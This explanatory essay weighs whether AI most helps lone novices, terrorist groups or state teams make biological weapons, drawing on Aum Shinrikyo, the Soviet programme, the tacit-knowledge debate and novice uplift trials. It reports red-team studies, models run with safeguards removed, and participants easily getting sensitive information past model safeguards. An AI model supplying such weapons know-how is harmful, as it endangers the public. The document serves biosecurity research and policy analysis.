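# State and Non-State Bioweapons Actors: Whom Would AI Help Most?

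## Who has tried to make biological weapons, and what "uplift" means

A biological weapon is a bacterium, virus or other living agent, or a poison produced by a living thing, that someone prepares to harm people, animals or crops. Governments built such weapons on a large scale in the twentieth century. Cults, terrorist groups and individuals have also tried, but rarely and mostly without success. Now that capable AI systems are widely available, researchers, companies and governments are asking whether AI could change that record, and they disagree about who would gain most. Some worry mainly about untrained individuals who could ask a chatbot for advice. Others worry about terrorist groups, or governments and other teams that already employ scientists. Such teams could also use biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins or genomes.

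### Kinds of actor

Analysts usually sort would-be attackers by the organisation behind them. A lone actor works without an organisation and may be a trained scientist or a novice (someone with little or no laboratory experience). A terrorist group or cult has members, money and leaders, but no government backing. Other groups have a government sponsor, which may supply funds, material or shelter. A state programme is a government's own organised effort to develop biological weapons. "Non-state actor" means any individual or organisation that is not part of a government.

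Real cases do not fit neatly into these categories. A government scientist who attacks alone is a lone actor with a state's training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had no state sponsor, according to The Diplomat's *Cult Shadow Still Looms Over Japan* (2011), yet it recruited at elite universities and placed skilled members in government ministries. For questions about AI, people's existing abilities often matter more than whom they work for. The term "expert team" here means a group with trained scientists, money and facilities, whether or not a state runs it.

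### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum ran the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme yet discovered. Most of the detail comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study based on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had concentrated on the cult's chemical weapons, because those had killed people. Philipp Bleek, a nonproliferation scholar who worked on the study's early stages, retold its findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

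Few non-state groups have had as much money, as many members or as much scientific training as the cult. It grew out of a yoga studio that Chizuo Matsumoto, later known as Shoko Asahara, opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. It had about 4,000 members by 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. By then it also had some two dozen properties in Japan and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological work had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a physician.

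In 1985 Asahara was predicting an apocalypse that he and his followers might avert. Later he taught that it was inevitable and that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. Bleek dates the last shift to after the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the cult spent heavily and won very few votes. By then members had killed a follower who wanted to leave, a lawyer who represented members' families, and the lawyer's wife and infant son. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the crimes themselves, and each crime made it harder for them to back out.

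After the election defeat, Asahara ordered his followers to obtain botulinum toxin, a bacterial nerve poison. The material they made had no effect on mice, and a member who fell into a vat of it and nearly drowned showed no sign of poisoning. The cult released it anyway in 1990, near sites including two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill and the police noticed nothing. That autumn, police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. The leaders took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities.

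Aum Shinrikyo resumed its work in 1992, this time with anthrax. Its releases in Tokyo the following year produced a foul smell and complaints from neighbours. They may have killed some birds and pets, but they caused no human casualties. Police collected samples but did not test them until after the 1995 subway attack. A second attempt with botulinum toxin, also in 1993, failed as well.

The cult now turned mainly to chemical weapons, which it had pursued alongside biological ones. Its two main chemical attacks used sarin, a nerve agent. The US State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2019* reports that the first killed seven people and injured about 500 in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, and that the second, on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killed 13 and led up to 6,000 to seek medical treatment. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* records that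 Asahara ordered the subway attack hurriedly after learning on 18 March of a likely police raid, and that it took place two days later. Asahara concluded from the biological failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

The cult was rich and determined, but it failed. On the technical side, Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained a harmful form of either agent, and adds that it faced further obstacles at every later stage. Its scientists also lacked tacit knowledge of working with bacteria, which is skill that people gain through practice and cannot fully write down.

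The organisational reasons are more relevant to what other groups might manage. Benjamin Wittes reprinted the study's ten main observations in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), and several concern how the cult ran itself. A small leadership circle did the key work, which protected the secret but excluded people whose skills the programme needed. Asahara could start and fund a project by command, but the same hierarchy gave money and authority to people who judged the science badly. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), leaders also exaggerated their projects' progress to please him. Police pressure was lax, but even the expectation of a raid set the work back. Rosenau argued in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001) that cults may be the organisations least suited to such a programme, because a paranoid and fantasy-prone atmosphere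 spoils scientific judgement.

These accounts agree on the facts but differ in their conclusions. Rosenau concluded that a deadly biological attack may be far harder than many had claimed. Bleek accepted that it is harder than popular accounts suggest, but attributed the cult's failure about equally to bungling and to the difficulty of the task, so a more competent group might succeed. Danzig and colleagues emphasized the cult's persistence. It kept returning to these weapons after accidents and failures and eventually killed people with sarin, so they read early failure as a possible warning. That inference is weaker for biological weapons than for chemical ones, because the cult succeeded after switching to chemical weapons, which Danzig and colleagues judged more accessible to terrorists, and its repeated attempts with biological agents never produced a working weapon.

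### Other attempts, and a state programme

A much smaller effort caused more illness than all of Aum's biological work. In 1984, followers of the Indian guru Rajneesh who lived on a commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant food in the town of The Dalles with *Salmonella* to keep voters at home during a county election. The attack infected 751 people and put 45 in hospital, but nobody died. Turner, Marinconz and Shimp (2025), in *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, see it as an example of the threat that a small, motivated organisation can pose with limited resources. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, a survey of the period, leaves it out of the main count because the bacterium has no potential for biological warfare and the plotters meant only to incapacitate people for a short time. The case can count as a success for a low-skill group if the harm in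 question is illness, but it is poor evidence about mass killing.

The same survey finds only one successful terrorist attack with a highly dangerous pathogen in those four decades, the anthrax letters that reached American journalists and politicians in autumn 2001 and killed five people. The FBI attributed them to Bruce Ivins, a US government biodefence scientist who died in 2008, before any trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a lone actor but also an insider, with professional training, access to a secure laboratory and the material already at hand, so his case has little bearing on what a novice could do.

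Al-Qaida also failed to acquire biological weapons, despite having money, contacts and a declared interest in them. According to *Anthrax revisited*, a review of the disease and its misuse, the group allegedly sought anthrax from the mid-1990s on, and US officials in Afghanistan reported in late 2001 that the effort had failed, despite speculation that Russian scientists had helped.

State programmes have been much larger than that of Aum, whose inner circle of about a dozen people also had a cult to run. The United States and the Soviet Union built arsenals of biological agents during the Cold War. The Soviet programme was the largest in history. It employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites and continued in secret for years after the Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. Even at that size, it faced long production delays.

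### Warnings and events since 2001

Officials expected far worse than what followed. In a 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the terrorism writer Peter Bergen compared the warnings with what happened. After the anthrax letters, Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit. Osama bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist in November 2001 that al-Qaida had chemical and nuclear weapons. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, partly because its leaders wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein held weapons of mass destruction and might pass them to al-Qaida, giving the group a state backer.

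The unconventional weapons terrorists used in the following two decades were crude and mostly chemical. Al-Qaida's branch in Iraq set off chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the CIA officer who led operations against the bombers recalled that the blasts killed people, not the chlorine. At its height, the Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and ruled more people than live in New York City, but its chemical weapons were not much better. Bergen also lists three men linked to jihadist groups who tried to make or prepare ricin, a plant poison, between 2003 and 2025. None of them used it in an attack.

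Difficulty only partly explains why biological attacks are so rare. Most terrorists have easier ways to kill. The gunman who attacked a nightclub in Orlando in 2016 had no training from any terrorist group and killed 49 people, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters did. People who could have tried to make a biological weapon may have seen no reason to.

Bergen nevertheless thinks that AI and synthetic biology may end this run of false alarms. Militants are often well educated. Bergen and Swati Pandey found in an earlier study of 79 people behind five major jihadist attacks that more than half had attended university, and more than half of those had taken scientific or technical degrees. Terrorists have also begun to use AI for operations. For a study that appeared in July 2026, the Cambridge University researcher Antonia Juelich spoke with 27 people who had once belonged to Boko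 Haram, a Nigerian group, and found that it had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, though not for weapons of mass destruction. Bergen also takes the present warnings more seriously because they come from leaders of the AI industry instead of politicians. This is a weak reason on its own, because those leaders know what their systems can do but have no special knowledge of what terrorists want or how well terrorists can organise.

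The record contains too few cases to settle the matter. Bleek counts only two known non-state efforts, Aum's and the 2001 letters, to make and spread biological agents through the air. A run of failures also doesn't prove that success is unlikely. If ten groups each had an alarming one-in-five chance of success, all ten would still fail about 11% of the time. The known cases may not be typical either. Nobody in authority noticed Aum's releases in 1990, and much of the programme came to light only because the cult later attacked the subway. Attempts stopped early may leave little public trace. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026), for example, reports that the AI company Anthropic blocked scientists in 2026 over work that could have supported biological weapons. Most importantly, nearly every case dates from before capable AI, so the record provides a baseline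 but doesn't show how much AI changes the risk.

### What "uplift" means

Uplift is the increase in what an actor can achieve with AI, compared with what the same actor could achieve using other available resources, such as the internet. A chatbot that repeats a textbook gives almost no uplift to someone who owns the textbook, even if the answer looks alarming. Because each actor is compared only with itself, a very dangerous team may get little uplift while a harmless beginner gets a lot.

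There are two common ways to express it. Relative uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies an actor's chance of success. Absolute uplift is the number of percentage points that AI adds to that chance. The two can point to different actors, and neither one measures danger to the public, which also depends on how many people try and on what happens if they succeed. A simple formula puts these together:

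**Added risk = number of actors who try × added chance of success for each × harm if one succeeds**

The middle term of the formula is absolute uplift. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI raises an untrained person's chance of making and using a biological weapon from 0.01% to 0.1%, and an expert team's chance from 20% to 30%. The untrained person gets more relative uplift, because their chance grows tenfold while the team's grows by half. But the team gets more absolute uplift, because its chance rises by 10 percentage points and the untrained person's rises by only 0.09.

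Now suppose that 200 such individuals and one such team try. The expected number of successes AI adds, meaning the average if the situation recurred many times, is 200 × 0.0009 = 0.18 for the individuals and 1 × 0.10 = 0.10 for the team. If every success does equal harm, AI adds more risk through the individuals. It adds more through the team if fewer than 112 individuals try, or if a success by the team does more than 1.8 times the harm of a success by an individual.

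| Invented case | Added risk from untrained individuals | Added risk from one expert team |
|---|---|---|
| 200 individuals, equal harm | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 50 individuals, equal harm | 0.045 | 0.10 |
| 200 individuals, team's success ten times as harmful | 0.18 | 1.00 |

*One unit of risk is the harm from one success by an untrained individual.*

Added risk also differs from total risk. In the case with 200 individuals and equal harm, the expected number of successes with AI is 0.20 for all the individuals together and 0.30 for the team. AI has added more risk through the individuals, but the team is still the larger threat. A government deciding what to guard against would want to know both the added risk and the total risk.

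The formula holds the number who try fixed, although AI might lead more people to try. If the 200 individuals became 400 because AI made the project look feasible, their expected successes would rise from 0.02 without AI to 0.40 with it, an increase of 0.38 instead of 0.18. "Success" also means different things for different actors. A terrorist group that obtains a weapon probably intends to use it, whereas a state may store its arsenal for decades, so any estimate of harm from a state programme has to include the chance that the state ever uses the weapons.

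## The argument that hands-on skill and organisation limit what AI can add

How far AI raises an actor's chance of success depends on what was holding that actor back. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues that it was rarely a lack of information. She and a colleague interviewed former scientists, technicians and managers from the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes, and she concluded that the main obstacles were acquiring practical skill and organising people so that they could share it. If she is right, a chatbot helps most with finding information, which was already the easiest part.

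She set out the argument in an article, *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012), and in a 2014 book with the same main title. A later article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, extends it to AI. "De-skilling" is the idea that new technology lets untrained people do work that once needed experts. Analysts have predicted this for biological weapons with each advance in biotechnology since the 1980s, and now with AI.

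### What instructions leave out

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can write down, for example in a published paper or a set of instructions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that such documents are always incomplete, because their authors also rely on tacit knowledge, some of which they don't know they have. Instructions also reflect the conditions in the authors' laboratory, so anyone working elsewhere has to adapt them, which itself takes skill.

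Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it, and a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan was supposed to produce it. The plant received extensive instructions and samples, but its staff could not make the weapon until a team from the Russian institute came to work alongside them. Adapting the process to the plant, its staff and local conditions took three more years of testing. The plant took five years in all to produce the weapon, and the result differed from the original design. Staff at the separate production site for a Soviet smallpox weapon also needed its designers on the spot.

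Stepnogorsk is good evidence that documents are not enough. The plant had government backing, instructions and samples, so a shortage of information or material cannot explain the delay. The case is weaker evidence about AI. The visiting scientists could answer questions, which a document cannot do, and they could also demonstrate the work. A chatbot can do some of the answering, and the history does not separate the value of the answers from that of the demonstration.

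Ordinary science has similar problems. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Belgian researcher who spent about a year at a New York laboratory mastering a technique that universities routinely teach, then could not repeat it at home. She also describes Western laser physicists who had long suspected their Soviet colleagues of fabricating certain measurements. After the Cold War, one of those colleagues came to Britain and showed them how to get the same results, but the British team still needed about a year of practice. She thinks they kept trying because they had seen that it could be done.

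### Teams, stages and secrecy

Individuals build up some tacit knowledge over years of practice. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that teams also develop "communal knowledge", which no single member fully possesses. When a team breaks up, its members keep their own skills, but the communal knowledge tends to disappear. An organisation's habits and division of work also matter, because they determine whether people learn from one another. A lone actor, however gifted, has no colleagues to learn from and cannot have all of a team's communal knowledge.

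After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid former weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they would not sell their skills abroad. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that she at first thought this policy made sense at every institute. After studying how the institutes worked, she concluded that at some of them it was preserving their most dangerous asset, a team that knew how to work together.

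A pathogen must also pass through several more stages of development before it becomes a weapon. These stages call for different kinds of expertise, and because the pathogen is alive, it can change or become contaminated along the way. Both the American and the Soviet programmes had agents that failed partway through. Skill with one agent transfers poorly to another, so a programme that gives up on its first choice has to do much of its learning again.

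Even experts can overlook this. Soon after the 2001 anthrax letters, she asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make such a weapon, and he replied that it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the work stage by stage. At each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would need to know, and by the end he had changed his mind. She says former American weapons scientists reacted the same way.

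Secret bioweapons programmes keep their people apart, so someone with a problem may not know that a colleague elsewhere has solved it. Their leaders also prefer people they trust to people who know the work. Iraq replaced competent scientists with loyal ones, and South Africa's programme put a dentist in charge of one of its facilities. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found the same obstacles in small programmes as in large ones.

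It is less clear how far these failures were inevitable. The interviewer for Hear This Idea asked whether past programmes had simply been badly run, in which case a more capable manager might do much better. The guest answered that hiding a programme pushes even competent people to organise it badly. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain every failure. The head of the South African programme had a great deal of freedom and used it to enrich himself, which another leader might not have done.

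### What this implies for novices, experts and states

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks AI adds little for novices. AI-written instructions can contain serious errors that a novice cannot spot. Even correct instructions would not give the novice hands-on skill or the judgement to adapt the work to a new place. This argument about skill and judgement is more durable than the one about errors, which will weaken as models become more accurate.

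Experts are in a better position because they can judge the advice and may use it to diagnose a failed experiment, though they still have to test the solution in the laboratory. They also start much closer to the goal, but still need time. When the Soviet Union founded a virology institute called Vector in the 1970s, its staff included leading specialists, and weapons scientists from another institute trained them. The staff still took about five years to learn weapons work, according to her interview with Hear This Idea. Veterans of the American programme, which had started from nothing, told her they had needed about two decades to feel they knew their agents well enough.

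States have also struggled. By her count, only the United States and the Soviet Union ever succeeded, and neither got what it wanted. Despite a vast expansion, the Soviet programme spent its last two decades trying and failing to build weapons from genetically engineered agents. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a published exchange with reviewers of her book, she attributes this failure to political interference, secrecy and a fragmented organisation, which kept the programme from using the expertise it already had. Better technical advice would not have removed those obstacles.

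AI may still help despite these limits. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley complained to Hear This Idea that people discuss each new technology as if it will either have no effect or transform everything, when analysts should ask how much it helps and whom. She agreed that even a 10% contribution would be a lot. If she is right about practical skill, people who already have laboratory experience are best placed to turn AI's advice into results.

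### Export controls and inspections

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's policy proposals aim to interrupt learning. She values export controls for the usual reason, that they deny a programme equipment, but also because they force it to buy from scattered suppliers. The equipment it gets then does not work well together, and the programme has to do extra research to make it fit. She therefore wants more help for countries with weak export controls or none.

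She also wants inspections under the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for checking compliance. Even if inspectors never catch anyone in the act, the prospect of a visit can make a programme stop, move its equipment or destroy its records, as happened in Iraq and the Soviet Union, and in Aum Shinrikyo when the cult feared a police raid. Such an interruption does more damage to a programme that depends on continuous practice than to one that depends on documents.

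She is more cautious on AI itself. She does not call it harmless, but she thinks regulation should be based on observing what working scientists can and cannot do with it rather than on worst cases. The weakness of this approach is that studies of laboratory work are slow, so their results may describe models that better ones have already replaced.

One reviewer of her book, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, suggested in the roundtable that if these weapons are so hard to make, governments might do better to let their enemies waste money on them. She replied that the weapons are difficult but not impossible to make, and that American intelligence has a poor record of judging who is close to having one.

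### The reply that tacit knowledge can be put into words

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND, an American research organisation, challenge this argument most directly. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), they argue that AI developers have a false sense of security because they rely on the tacit-knowledge barrier. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, Brent and McKelvey treat tacit knowledge as whatever people find hard to put into words, then divide it into smaller abilities. They say much of each ability can be described after all, and that an AI model can describe it. They add that safety tests overlook the help AI gives to both skilled people and beginners.

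Their main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right extremist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no scientific training and learned what he needed largely from the internet, though he also had to solve problems his sources had not prepared him for. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes learn difficult technical work without a teacher, which a strict reading of the tacit-knowledge argument would rule out.

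Breivik's case is still a limited guide to biological weapons. He worked with chemicals, which are more stable than living organisms. A single success also doesn't show how many people tried something similar and failed. And because he worked without AI, his case is evidence about the barrier rather than about how much AI would help. If the internet was already enough for someone like him, AI would have had less to add.

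Brent and McKelvey also questioned three chatbots released in 2024 about a laboratory task and judged their guidance accurate. This finding is serious, and newer models are stronger, but the test consisted of conversations and did not measure whether an untrained person could have done the work.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers this kind of argument, though she does not name Brent and McKelvey. She accepts that scientists can make some tacit knowledge explicit when they work side by side and talk, but she objects that analysts treat all tacit knowledge as if it were of this kind. Unconscious habits and a team's shared knowledge cannot simply be written down as a list of tips. The disagreement is partly about definitions, but changing the definition would not settle it, because a beginner might still need months of practice to perform a task even if people could describe every step.

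### The reply that AI is eroding the barrier

Richard Moulange works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, he pointed to results from the Virology Capabilities Test, which the American non-profit SecureBio developed. Test-takers are told about or shown laboratory work, often work that has gone wrong, and have to explain it. The answers depend on practical experience that textbooks tend to leave out.

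On one virology test, virologists scored about 22% on questions from their own specialities, teams of experts scored about 40%, and OpenAI's best model in early 2025 scored about 45%. Moulange concludes that nobody can still claim AI will never overcome the obstacle of tacit knowledge, and complains that many security specialists have never heard of the test.

The result does weaken one part of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's position. Asked on Hear This Idea about a machine that could look at cells and tell a user whether they were healthy, she doubted it could work without a human somewhere in the process. Many of the test's questions include pictures, and models have outscored virologists on them, so models can make at least some of the judgements that scientists learn by eye.

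The scores are weaker evidence of who could do the work. Moulange acknowledges that a written test cannot easily measure hands-on skill. The test also gives the model a clear account of the problem, whereas a novice would first have to notice that something was wrong and describe it properly. The experts scored low even though they do virology for a living, so their skill must depend on more than what the test measures.

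AI also differs from the earlier technologies in the de-skilling debate because a chatbot can help users solve the problems that new laboratory tools create. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that such tools solve some problems but create others that only a skilled user can resolve. That was a good reason to discount past predictions about kits and machines, but it applies less well to AI, so the earlier false alarms are a weaker guide than they seem.

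Automation might eventually matter more than advice. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by working under someone experienced. Automated laboratories exist, but experts have to adjust them for each new kind of work. Even the most sceptical specialists Olvera interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots to make expertise easier to transfer one day. One reader with experience of handling DNA replied that the essay exaggerated the skill most routine tasks require. Olvera and the reader may both be right, since some tasks in a weapons programme may be harder than others.

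### Does the evidence from states apply to small groups?

Most of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes from governments that wanted military weapons. She told the roundtable that Aum Shinrikyo, her one terrorist case, had operated more like a state than most terrorist groups do. A small group might want something much less ambitious than a military weapon.

Jacques Hymans, who studies nuclear proliferation, pressed this point in the same exchange. Armies want weapons with predictable effects that will not harm their own troops, while a group that only wants to kill people has less need for either. Hymans noted that anthrax escaped from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979, before the programme had what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would call a working weapon, and argued that the accident could have been far deadlier. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the release was an accident, not an attack,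 and that the agent was still under development. The anthrax also came from a large state programme, so the case is poor evidence of what a small group could make.

She counts a programme as successful only if it produces a weapon that can cause mass casualties. This definition excludes the Rajneeshees' contamination of restaurant food. It also makes South Africa's programme a failure, although Hymans points out that the programme did its main job, which was to supply poisons for assassinations. Her evidence therefore bears strongly on mass killing but only weakly on smaller attacks.

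A small group has fewer departments to coordinate and less need to pass knowledge between distant sites, so it would avoid some of the Soviet programme's problems. But it is also less likely to have the necessary skills among its members, and it has nobody like the visitors to Stepnogorsk to call on. For a group that wants mass casualties, these disadvantages probably outweigh the advantages.

The remaining dispute is factual. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects people without a laboratory background to keep failing at the practical work, however good the advice becomes. Brent and McKelvey expect a motivated person with a capable model to get much further. Evidence from historical programmes cannot settle the dispute because none of them had AI, and neither can written tests, which involve no practical work. An experiment that gives novices real laboratory tasks, with and without AI, can at least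 begin to show whether a chatbot's guidance can replace practice and a teacher.

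## The argument that individuals and small groups gain most, and the experiments with novices

The core of the case for worrying most about individuals and small groups is that an expert adviser makes more difference to an untrained person working alone, who has nobody to ask, than to a virologist, who can ask a colleague. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives a developer's version of this argument for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. The internet is full of contradictory information, and a website cannot respond when a procedure goes wrong. A capable model could point to reliable information and supply know-how that people otherwise pick up by experience. The case is stronger if Brent and McKelvey are right that models can put such know-how into words.

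Few governments have ever built biological weapons, while millions of people have science degrees. Almost none of these people want to hurt anyone, but the more of them who could make a weapon, the more likely it is that they include someone who wants to do harm. Some such people are also hard to deter. A government has to fear retaliation and a terrorist movement needs supporters, but a person who wants society to collapse may not care about retaliation or support.

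Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that the people who know least may also be least able to use advice, so even a large relative increase in their chances could leave them very unlikely to succeed.

### An estimate of the risk from lone actors

Righetti (2025) quantified this argument in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI. The report estimates how likely individuals and groups of up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, are to cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti chose these actors partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves AI the most room to make a difference.

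The estimate works like the formula for added risk, but with more terms. For each of three groups, Righetti estimates its size, what share could make a virus in a laboratory, what share would get past the police and other safeguards, and how many would try in a given year. The other two terms are the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, about 20%, and the number of deaths if it does, about 2.5 million.

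The AI scenario is hypothetical. It assumes that future systems enable another 10% of science graduates to make a complex virus, that these systems also help produce attack plans which experts judge satisfactory, and that nobody adds new safeguards.

| Group | People | Able to make a virus, without AI | Able to make a virus, with AI | Attempts a year per million capable people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
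| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 0.3, with or without AI |
| Graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 0.03, rising to 0.06 with AI |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01, rising to 0.02 with AI |

*Rounded estimates from Righetti.*

In this scenario the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone actor rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The number of capable people grows about elevenfold, but the risk grows only about sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that the newly capable people are less inclined to try than the PhDs.

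Most of the increase comes from the science graduates. The PhDs get the largest absolute uplift, 20 percentage points each, but there are too few of them to add much. The third group is ten times the size of the graduate group, but its members remain much less capable. So even in an estimate built around lone actors, most of the added risk comes from people with some scientific education rather than complete beginners.

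Righetti's estimates are very uncertain, with a 90% range for the yearly chance of 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 13% with it. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and gave their own figures, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. That agreement is mildly reassuring, but the reviewers were responding to Righetti's analysis and relied on the same sparse history.

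### Planning on paper

Early experiments on whether AI has come close to Righetti's scenario tested planning. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, January 2024) describes a red-team study at RAND, an exercise in which people play the attacker so that others can judge how far an attacker would get. Twelve teams of three had seven weeks to plan a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two chatbots from summer 2023. Experts in biology and security then scored each plan's feasibility from 1 to 9.

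Plans made with AI averaged 3.30, and plans made without it averaged 3.52. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan reached the level the judges called satisfactory. Some teams complained that their chatbot refused to answer, and others complained that checking its answers took time.

Each of the main teams was supposed to include someone with biology experience, so they were not novices. Mouton and colleagues also ran two teams that had little knowledge of biology or chatbots. Both had AI, and their plans ranked last and third from last of the 15. A team of chatbot specialists ranked first, but fewer judges assessed its plan, and the researchers credited its score mainly to careful reading rather than to the model.

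In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) objected that RAND's conclusion was too broad. Walsh argued that a study with so few teams can easily miss a real difference, that a plan is a long way from a weapon, and that nobody could tell which models the result applied to because RAND did not name the chatbots. The objection about the number of teams is sound, but a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the data are compatible with AI raising the average score by up to about 0.8 of a point, which would still have left the average plan far below satisfactory.

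Walsh made similar criticisms of an OpenAI study from the same period, in which people worked alone to find the information needed for one scenario. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Critics replied that the difference would have been statistically significant if OpenAI had not applied a correction that set a stricter standard.

Later models helped participants more in this kind of test. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude models with their safeguards removed. Those who used the Claude 4 models of 2025 scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes. Anthropic's account of its own trial is brief, but a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate how dangerous its product is, and the difference from RAND's result is consistent with the improvement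 in models over those two years.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), from the AI company Scale AI, SecureBio and universities, reported a larger comparison in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 biology novices difficult problems from eight sets of test questions and computer tasks. Some problems allowed up to 13 hours of work. The novices had either the internet alone or the internet and several leading AI models from mid-2025.

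Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had used the internet without AI on three of the four tests with expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

The comparison with experts makes the novices look somewhat better than they were, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study was also only partly randomized. The 47 participants with a technical background each worked either with or without AI, but the ten with no technical background alternated between working with it and without it. Neither limitation is likely to explain a fourfold difference.

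It is harder to tell what the fourfold difference measures. Models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people had not learned to get the best from the models. It also means that on many of these problems the model could produce the answer and the novice had only to pass it on, whereas laboratory work requires the person to do much more.

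### Novices in a laboratory

In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot in which eight people attempted basic tasks. AI made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many believe, but acknowledged that the pilot was too small and the tasks too easy to show much.

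The research group Active Site then ran a far larger randomized controlled trial, which assigns people by chance to use a tool or go without it. The group recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Most were undergraduates, and half studied biology or a related subject. From June to August 2025, they worked on five tasks in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The three core tasks together stood in for the work of making a virus.

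Participants received goals but no instructions or coaching. Seventy-six were randomly assigned to use only the internet, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous answers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but that difference fell just short of significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant.

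Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned. It suggested that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. On this model, the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. AI users also got further through the work and were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

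The trial offers some evidence for each side of the dispute over tacit knowledge. More than half of the participants without AI learned to grow cells using only the internet, although the researchers had expected this task to be hard to learn without a teacher. But more than nine in ten participants in each group failed to finish the core tasks, even with a stocked laboratory and weeks to practise.

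### Why the two kinds of result differ

The two 2026 studies used similar models, so a difference in AI cannot explain why novices gained fourfold in tasks done at a computer but gained little or nothing measurable in the laboratory. The explanation must lie in the tasks or in how people used the models.

Novices in a laboratory don't get the clear description of the problem that a written test provides. Many participants in the Active Site trial never used all of the models' capabilities, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for analysis. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because video shows movements that text can only describe. On another task, the problem was that the models often gave wrong answers.

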